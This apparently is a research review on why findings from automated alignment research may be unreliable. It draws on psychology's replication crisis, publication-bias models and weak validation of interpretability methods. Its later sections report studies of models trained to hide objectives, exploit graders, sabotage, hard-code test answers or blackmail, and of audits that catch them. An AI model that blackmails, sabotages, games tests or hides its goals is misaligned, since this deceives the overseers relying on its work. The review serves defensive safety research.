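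Companies have reported different results from training on such documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents appeared on tests that resembled the documents, tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason, and did not extend to more realistic tests. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so either result could be specific to its setting.

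In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his summary, not a measured rate, but it comes from the company that has published the most encouraging results on automated alignment research.

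This evidence suggests using scores to find promising methods, then testing the best ones with broader audits that the agents can't access. It is a separate question whether even a large set of these proxy scores can show that a model is safe. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for a large public benchmark of safety research tasks, so that companies would compete to build the best safety research assistant. Agents could then take over problems such as resistance to jailbreaks, while people decide which scores are worth raising. frmsaul concedes that some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues could test models up to 4.7 times as large because those models already existed.

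## Psychology: how false findings accumulate when feedback is weak

Psychology is a useful comparison because researchers have repeated hundreds of its published studies, which gives a rough idea of how often its findings hold up. Agents have not done alignment research for long enough to have such a record. Feedback in psychology is often weak. People differ a lot, so results are noisy, and a questionnaire score or a reaction time may be only loosely related to what the researcher cares about, such as prejudice or self-control. Repeating a study can take months, and few researchers did it because journals preferred new findings.

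### A hundred studies repeated

Psychologists usually judge an experiment by its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tested how often such results replicate. The collaboration's 270 members repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review each plan, and registered the plans publicly before running the studies. They reported every result, including failures to replicate.

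Of the original studies, 97% reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats of those studies found one. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 repeats should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect was also half as large in the repeats. The table gives effects as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Journal and field | Repeats with a significant effect | Average effect, original | Average effect, repeat |
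|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Personality and Social Psychology | 23% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Psychological Science, social | 29% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Journal of Experimental Psychology, cognitive | 48% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Psychological Science, cognitive | 53% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| All | 36% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Cognitive psychologists, who study topics such as memory and attention, more often measure the same person many times. This reduces noise and may partly explain why their results held up better.

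Results with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. When the original p-value was below 0.001, 63% of the replications succeeded, compared with 18% when it was above 0.04. Surprising results replicated less often. The original team's experience made almost no difference, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience builds little skill without rapid and reliable feedback.

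### What a failed repeat means

A repeat can fail because the original result was a fluke, because the repeat missed a real effect, or because it differed from the original in some way that matters. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the last two could account for most of the failures. In one case, the original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

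To estimate how much such differences matter, Gilbert and colleagues used an earlier project, Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had each tried to repeat the same set of findings. When they treated one laboratory's result as the original, only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell within its margin of error. By that standard, about a third of the Open Science Collaboration's repeats would have failed even if every original finding had been true. They also found that repeats succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and 15.4% when they had not.

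Anderson, Bahník and other members of the project replied in the same journal. Their *Response to Comment* (2016) pointed out that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues criticised, and that a fourth study had replicated successfully. Authors who doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a repeat, which would explain the link between endorsement and success without any fault in the repeats.

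Their best argument is that 83% of the repeats found weaker effects than the originals. If studies differed only through chance and local conditions, many repeats should have found stronger effects. Selective publication would produce this pattern. A small study reaches significance more easily when luck exaggerates its effect, so a journal that prints mostly significant results will print mostly exaggerated ones.

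Gilbert and colleagues were right that one repeat is weak evidence about one finding. The project's researchers chose sample sizes to detect effects as large as the published ones. A study with 70 participants, about the size of the typical repeat, detects a correlation of 0.40 about 93% of the time, but a correlation of 0.20 only about 38% of the time. The project's success rate was roughly what it would have been if every original effect had been real but half as large as reported. However, effects in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology fell by about three quarters, so some were probably close to zero.

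The project therefore gives good evidence that published effects were too large, but much weaker evidence about how many were false. The Open Science Collaboration stressed that it had not shown any effect to be true or false. Anderson and colleagues concluded that neither optimism nor pessimism about psychology was yet justified.

### The newest large test

The SCORE programme, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, repeated the exercise on a wider range of subjects. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers using new data. The papers had appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals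 covering psychology, economics, education, political science, sociology and business.

About half of the papers replicated (49.3%), as did 55.1% of individual claims. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. The typical repeat had 545 participants or other data points, compared with 206 in the original, so small samples in the repeats are a less convincing explanation for the failures than they were in 2015. In 9.7% of the papers, the repeat found a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern.

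The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which means that an original result that may be exaggerated is used as evidence for itself. Some of the lowest came from requiring the two effects to be about the same size, so a replication that finds a clear but smaller effect counts as a failure.

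Tyner and colleagues selected only positive results, so they would have seen some decline even in a field without bad practices. They also warn that a successful replication does not prove the original interpretation, because both studies can share a faulty measure, such as the honesty quiz in the first section.

### How many positive findings are true

Ten years before the first of these projects, Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed how a field could fill with false findings even if most researchers followed the usual rules. His calculation needs three quantities:

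- R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test
- α, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive, usually 5%
- power, the chance that a test of a true hypothesis comes out positive

Suppose that a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so R is 0.1. With 80% power, researchers find 80 of the true effects. They also get 50 false positives, because 5% of 1,000 is 50. Of the 130 positive findings, 80 are true, or 62%. In general,

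share true = power × R / (power × R + α).

In this example, 38% of positive findings are false because false hypotheses are so much more common than true ones. People often mistake the 5% threshold for a limit on this share. If power falls to 20%, researchers find only 20 true effects but still get 50 false positives, so the share of positive findings that are false rises to 71%.

Ioannidis then added bias, u, defined as the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. They might drop participants who don't fit the hypothesis, try several outcome measures or search for a subgroup that shows the effect. With u = 0.3 and 20% power, 24 of the 80 missed true effects are reported as positive, as are 285 of the 950 correct negatives. The field then has 44 true findings and 335 false ones.

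| Power | Bias | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 20% | none | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 80% | 30% | 86 | 335 | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 44 | 335 | 12% |

Bigger studies help much less once there is bias. Quadrupling statistical power raises the share of true findings only from 12% to 20%, because larger samples don't remove the 285 results that researchers turned from negative to positive.

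Competition can do similar damage even when no individual study is biased. If ten independent teams test each hypothesis with 80% power, at least one will get a positive result for nearly all the true hypotheses, but also for 40% of the false ones. If only the positive results are reported, about 20% of the claims will be true. A single agent creates the same problem if it tries ten independent analyses and reports only the one that came out positive.

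Ioannidis imagines a field in which every hypothesis is false, such as a literature linking 60 nutrients to a particular tumour when none of them affects it. The size of the reported effects would then measure only the bias in the research, and among such fields, the one reporting the largest effects would be the most biased. He also expects more false findings where methods are still experimental and researchers report only their best results, and gives artificial intelligence methods as an example.

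The formula is simple arithmetic, so critics have mostly disputed the inputs Ioannidis chose. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected, but argued that his proof was partly circular because his model gave studies so little weight as evidence that hardly any could have produced a convincing result. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any significance threshold, and that most findings outside large randomised trials would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true even without bias.

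The results depend heavily on R, which nobody can observe directly. If half of the tested hypotheses are true, the share of true findings in the unbiased cases rises to 94% with high power and 80% with low power. The title of *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) also suggests that dividing findings into true and false is crude. Many effects in SCORE seem to have been real but too small to matter much. The formula is therefore better for showing which conditions make findings unreliable than for estimating how many false findings a field contains.

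It also shows that repetition helps much less when the studies share a bias. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) found that repeating studies raises the share of findings that are true. In the first row of the table, a second independent positive result would raise that share from 62% to 96%. In the last row, a second positive result with the same bias would raise it only from 12% to 15%. Agents that rerun their own analysis with the same flawed script are in much the same position as the researchers in the last row.

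### How unpublished negatives turn a false claim into a fact

One false positive does little harm if later studies correct it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen et al., 2016) models how this correction can fail. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, journals publish nearly all the positive results but only some of the negative ones, and readers adjust their belief in the claim after each published result. Once that belief is high enough, the community treats the claim as a fact and stops testing it.

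Suppose, for example, that readers initially give a claim a 50% chance of being true, that studies have 80% power, and that the significance threshold is 5%. A positive result is 16 times as likely if the claim is true (80% against 5%), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 20%), so it divides those odds by 4.75.

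Now suppose the claim is false and researchers test it 60 times. On average, they will get 3 positive results and 57 negative ones. Readers' final belief depends on how many of the negative results they see.

| Negative results published | Positive results published | Readers' belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 57 | 3 | 99.98% |
| 3 of 57 | 3 | 97% |
| 6 of 57 | 3 | 26% |
| 12 of 57 | 3 | 0.003% |

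Readers go wrong only because they take the published studies for a fair sample. Every published result is genuine, and readers reason correctly from what they see. In this example, publishing about a fifth of the negative results is enough to expose the false claim. But chance results can still support a false claim for a while, and if the community accepts it during that time, later negative results may never appear.

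Nissen and colleagues found that false claims often become accepted as facts unless researchers publish enough of their negative results. Adjusting the analysis until something is significant makes this worse by producing more false positives. They also found that a field can correct itself if negative results become easier to publish as a claim approaches acceptance, because true and false claims then become easier to tell apart. It is plausible that negative results do become easier to publish at that stage, since a failure to find a famous effect is newsworthy.

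Psychologists spent almost two decades building on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes many follow-up experiments and reviews that treated it as an established effect. Then in 2016, a large preregistered study across many laboratories found little support for it.

### How rewarding output spreads poor methods

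Publication bias explains why readers accept false claims. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) offers a reason why researchers often don't respond by improving their methods. In the paper's computer model, laboratories choose how much effort to put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Researchers trained in laboratories that publish more go on to start more new laboratories, where they use the methods they learned with slight changes. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false findings rises.

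A simplified version shows why. Suppose that there are ten false hypotheses for every true one, and that all laboratories have 80% power. A careful laboratory tests 11 hypotheses a year with a 5% false positive rate. On average it gets 0.8 true findings and 0.5 false ones, or 1.3 papers. A hasty laboratory tests 22 hypotheses a year with a 20% false positive rate, and averages 1.6 true findings and 4 false ones, or 5.6 papers. If only positive results count, the hasty laboratory looks more than four times as productive.

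If 10% of laboratories are hasty at first, and each new generation copies existing laboratories in proportion to the number of papers they publish, the hasty share rises to 32% after one generation, 67% after two and 90% after three. This happens even though no researcher cheats or changes methods. The hasty researchers may sincerely believe their approach works, because it has brought them many publications and a successful career.

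Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat each other's studies and penalised those whose findings failed. This slowed the decline in the quality of methods but did not stop it, because careless laboratories whose claims nobody retested kept their advantage and others went on copying them.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" supports its model with a review of six decades of studies of statistical power in the behavioural sciences, which found no improvement although methodologists had complained about low power throughout. This fits the paper's explanation, that scientists are selected for how much they publish, but it would also fit a simpler one, that most psychologists couldn't afford large samples. The model shows that this selection is enough to ruin methods, but it can't show how much of psychology's trouble came from it.

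The outcome also depends on what is rewarded. Srikanth and colleagues selected versions of a research agent by their results on hidden data, and reward hacking became less frequent. Selecting by the number of positive findings would have favoured versions that produce more of them, whether or not they were true.

### Positive results and the hierarchy of the sciences

If weak feedback lets false findings build up, fields with weaker feedback should show more signs of them. In *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) took 2,434 papers from many disciplines that explicitly tested a hypothesis and counted how many reported support for it. The share was 70% in space science and about 92% in psychology and psychiatry, where the odds of a positive result were around five times as high. Biological fields tended to fall between the physical and social sciences.

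A 92% rate of positive results is hard to reach through honest reporting alone. With 80% power, a field would get 80% positive results if every hypothesis it tested were true, and 12% in the example with ten false hypotheses for each true one. To reach 92%, psychologists would need hypotheses that are nearly always true and studies that almost never miss an effect, and the repeat studies make both hard to believe.

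Weak feedback is one possible reason for the difference between fields. An astronomer who reports a false signal can expect others to point their telescopes at the same part of the sky, while a psychologist could expect to hear nothing for years. But there are several other explanations:

- Psychologists may test safer hypotheses, including some that are close to common sense.
- Their predictions may be vaguer. "Stress affects memory" counts as confirmed whether memory gets better or worse.
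- They may more often write the hypothesis after seeing the data, so that the two always agree.
- A negative result may be worth more in physics, where theories make exact predictions and ruling out a value is a useful finding.
- Papers that announce a hypothesis test may be typical of psychology but unusual in astronomy, in which case Fanelli compared different kinds of work.

Some of these result from weak feedback. A researcher can get by with a vague prediction only if nobody requires the theory to make a precise one. Others, such as safer hypotheses, would make the positive results more likely to be true.

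Replication rates are a more direct test, and they support the feedback explanation only partly. The difference between cognitive and social psychology fits it. But Tyner and colleagues found success rates between 42.5% and 63.1% across their six disciplines, and these differences were well within chance. Laboratory biology, which Fanelli's ranking places above psychology, has also done badly. The Open Science Collaboration cites two companies that reproduced landmark results in cell biology in only 11% and 25% of attempts, although neither published enough detail for anyone to check why. A field with physical experiments and objective measurements can evidently still accumulate errors if nobody repeats the work.

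### What cheap AI output changes

Agents affect both mechanisms because they make studies take much less time and effort. Karpathy's agent ran twelve experiments an hour. At that rate, 60 tests of a false claim would take five hours, and the three false positives could be in a draft the same day. The agent could also report the 57 negatives with almost no extra work. Whether faster experiments help or harm therefore depends largely on which claims agents test and which results they report.

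In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took research questions from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses. Scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the preprints, and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the preprints that predicted no effect, none of the models made that prediction.

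Models also rated ideas too leniently, scoring nearly all of them slightly above the middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The models rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the scientists' ratings did not support. Using such models to decide which results are worth reporting could create a new source of publication bias.

Bao and colleagues found that, across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any negative finding or statement of no effect had been falling, but rose again after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but the data don't show which authors used it or for what. Researchers may also have moved to larger datasets, in which more effects reach significance. The study left out the preprint server that carries most AI papers, so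 it provides little evidence about AI research itself. Many of the models it tested are also now old.

Bao and colleagues also simulated a field that combines many noisy studies to estimate a range of effects. One setting controls how much of the research AI does. A higher setting produces more studies, which average out random error. It also makes errors more similar across studies, adds a shared bias, and raises the share of negative results that stay hidden, from 75% to 85%.

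The similarity of errors limits how much the extra studies can help. If each study has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n studies is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging 100 studies with independent errors cuts the variance to 1% of a single study's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls only to 10.9%, about what nine independent studies would achieve, and adding more studies can't bring it below 10%. Agents that run the same model, read the same papers and reuse the same code could easily make errors with a much higher correlation.

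In the simulation, knowledge is greatest at an intermediate level of AI use. That level is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain less from new ones. Bao and colleagues call the simulation an illustration and did not fit its settings to data. They assumed that AI would increase all three harms, so the simulation was likely to show knowledge falling once AI use passed some level. The assumed rise in unpublished negative results is also modest. In the earlier example of 60 tests, if 85% of the negative results went unpublished, about nine would still be published, and readers would still put the chance that the false claim is true below 1%.

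Chauhan describes how a biased literature could affect agents that learn from it. He defines the null result gap as the share of claims that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, he estimates a gap of 56 percentage points (92% − 36%). An agent could widen the gap by finding mostly positive papers, summarising them too confidently and passing the summaries to an AI judge that gives higher scores to confident writing. Chauhan assigns these three steps factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and multiplies them to get an amplification of 2.18.

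Chauhan chose the factors behind that figure with other studies in mind but did not measure them in any working system. By definition, no factor can be less than 1, so the calculation could never show that an agent had reduced the bias. Elsewhere in the paper, he includes the gap itself in the product and gets 1.22. Calculating the 56 points also means counting every failed repeat as a false claim, which the Open Science Collaboration warned against.

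His descriptions of how errors could spread are more useful than the figure. An agent that finds only the older papers on ego depletion could propose a self-control programme based on it, with accurate citations. Several agents could draw the same false conclusion from the same papers, and a later agent could count their reports as independent confirmations. In the example with Bayes' rule, three independent positive results raise a reader's belief from 50% to 99.98%. Three reports based on the same data should raise it only to 94%, as one result would.

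Chauhan found no direct evidence that agents have yet passed off repeated claims as replications, but he cites evidence that some of the conditions for it exist. In one test, a ChatGPT model wrote 6,510 quality assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised similar concerns, and none of the assessments mentioned the problem. A person who knows the field might remember that a result had failed to replicate, but an agent can know this only if the failure is in its training data or in something it reads, and many failures in psychology were never reported outside the laboratory.

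Automated research could avoid that gap, because agents can save every attempt. Chen and colleagues, for example, could check all 1,601 methods that their agents tried, including those that failed. Psychologists needed preregistration and similar reforms to make even some of their failed studies visible. A company with complete logs has its own negative results, but outsiders and their agents can learn from them only if the company publishes them.

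## Interpretability: explanations that are hard to test

Unlike psychologists, interpretability researchers can record every number inside the model they study, change any of them and repeat the experiment exactly. But nobody knows in advance how a trained model arrives at its outputs, so researchers often have nothing to compare an explanation with. An interpretability claim is a claim that some part of a model represents a particular thing or does a particular job, for example that a certain pattern of activity stands for French text. The claim can sound plausible and fit a lot of data even if the model never uses the pattern.

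### Features and their explanations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, since it may be high for several unrelated topics. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers, because each concept has its own direction (a particular combination of the numbers) and only a few concepts are active at once.

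A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these concepts. It approximates the activations x by a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each direction d is a feature, and its weight z, which is never negative, measures how active the feature is. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) splits the 2,304 activations in one layer of a small Google model into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

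There are too many features for people to describe by hand, so a language model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a short explanation. A judge model then uses the explanation to predict which of some other passages activate the feature. If the judge is right about 45 of 50 active passages and 45 of 50 inactive ones, the explanation scores 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

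This score measures how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity, but not what the model does with the feature afterwards. An explanation can therefore score well even if removing the feature would not change the model's behavior.

The explanation can also be misleading in ways that a judge would not notice. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an untrained network. The explanation of one feature began with nouns for people who train others, but the passages behind it mentioned trainers at a tennis club, simulators called task trainers, and running shoes. The feature apparently responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning.

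### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Running a method on a random network is a useful control, because such a network has learned nothing for the method to find. Researchers first did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some of these maps still looked plausible after they replaced the classifier's learned numbers with random ones. Such a map may only trace the outlines of objects, which requires no learning.

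The title refers to a brain-scan study from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found activity related to the task in parts of the salmon's brain, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 50,000 places and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem active by chance.

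Heap and colleagues ran the equivalent test on autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and judged explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder. The random versions did worse for the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew, and for the largest model the results for the trained and random versions overlapped.

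Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where every token received new random numbers each time it appeared, so the network could not identify a repeated word. A random network can still preserve the identity of the word it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The usual score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues criticise the score but do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

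*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B random ones. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number of controls can give a significant result.

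The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's activations. It uses 100 random networks for each of three tasks. In the first task, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. In the second task, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. The third task was to locate places on a map from their names. The numbers that Pythia assigns to the words before its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random networks, which supported the claim that it had learned something about geography.

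Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison for autoencoders, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, so autoencoders can recover the true features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have done so.

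They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding one part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
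| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rest of each autoencoder could still learn, and in one version each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. They may therefore have learned something real. But a researcher who saw only these scores would have little chance of telling the partly random autoencoders from the fully trained ones.

### Tests against simpler methods

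An autoencoder could still be worth using if it helped with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than turning up the matching autoencoder feature. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder probes, and gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

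Defenders of autoencoders reply that some of these tests used the features badly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) repeated the AxBench test, using labelled examples to select and label features. The autoencoders then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. This suggests that poor labels caused much of the earlier failure. The result is less encouraging for discovering unknown concepts, because the method relies on labelled examples, and a researcher who has those can often train an ordinary classifier or fine-tune the model directly.

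There is also evidence that autoencoders can find more in trained networks on some tasks. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Even an unreliable method can suggest ideas for later testing, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts that use from its statistical requirements, but readers can be misled if they treat those ideas as findings before they are tested.

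### Interventions

A better test is to change the supposed mechanism and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an agent that investigates whether a model uses information about gender. The agent trains a probe to see whether gender can be predicted from the model's activations, then pushes the activations along the direction the probe found. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the information probably affects its behaviour.

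Several explanations can still fit the result of an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off B sees no change and may conclude that A produces the output, while one who switches off A instead may conclude that B does. Both explanations correctly predict the network's output when both parts are on, and they are equally simple.

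A different intervention exposes the error. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters. In a large model, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them.

Intervention tests also need controls. In the test reported in the last row of the table above, the partly random autoencoders did as well as the fully trained ones.

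### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can create a test with a known answer by training a model to have a hidden property and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide this. Three teams, which had access to the model's parameters and training data, found the hidden objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a similar model for others to test their methods on.

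Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, but agents can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used this ability to compare investigative tools on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. They planted each behaviour both with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

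The investigator, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. A stricter rule would give lower success rates.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
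| A helper model prompts it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the openings of its replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's activations. Autoencoders helped little on average but made a large difference in some cases. With one model that criticised AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without autoencoders, 8 of 16 with them, and 15 of 16 with a helper model that wrote the openings of replies.

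Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. For a model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to software tests, the autoencoder highlighted features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty harmed the investigations, because the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the agent pursued these false leads. A tool that looks informative when researchers test it alone can therefore fail to help an automated investigation, or even mislead it.

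Anthropic also used planted cases to test the audits it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, a result that coin flips would produce about 3% of the time.

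The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had nearly always flagged it correctly in individual conversations, but this evidence was lost among thousands of results. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The test was also easy in one respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

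Success with planted properties is weaker evidence about natural ones. Short training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so the behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually over long training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found another possible shortcut in models with planted medical biases. Agents that could only talk to these models succeeded much more often when a model readily described its bias (a correlation of 0.79), but a model with a natural bias may never describe it.

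Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, averaged over tools, succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 20% chance of having a hidden problem, and an audit finds nothing. If audits detect 51.3% of such problems and never raise false alarms, the chance falls to 11%. If they detect 22.2%, it falls only to 16%. Nobody knows which group, if either, a natural problem would resemble.

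### Agents that do the interpreting

Agents now also propose and test explanations. They can examine thousands of features, and if few of the candidate explanations are true, Ioannidis's formula predicts many false positives unless the tests are strict.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system in which one agent searches for relevant features and another explains them. The second agent starts with an ordinary explanation, then writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and revises the explanation. In one case, the first explanation described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French.

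Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then ranked all the explanations of each feature on seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates do not establish that revising helps, because each original competed against up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. With only two revisions, it would still do so 67% of the time. Examples like the French feature do suggest that revising sometimes helps.

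The ranking has two further weaknesses. The agent writes the test passages for its own explanations, so it may miss passages that would refute them. The system can test whether changing a feature affects the model's output, but by default the result doesn't count towards the ranking.

Some evaluations ask a language model to rate explanations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such ratings with a practical test of whether explanations of how AI agents had changed during training helped distinguish early behaviour from late. Of the three kinds of explanation tested, those from a language model that summarised the records got the highest ratings but did worst in the practical test, where only 21% gave significant help.

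In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), agents design statistical models to be easy for other language models to interpret. Held-out scores correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, so the scores capture something useful. According to the paper, it is unclear whether people would also find the statistical models easy to interpret.

### Checking agents against human experts

Another approach is to give an agent a problem that human researchers have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined this approach with six published studies of circuits. A circuit is a group of a model's components that together perform a task. One of the tasks was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components were attention heads, which determine what information a token receives from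 earlier tokens.

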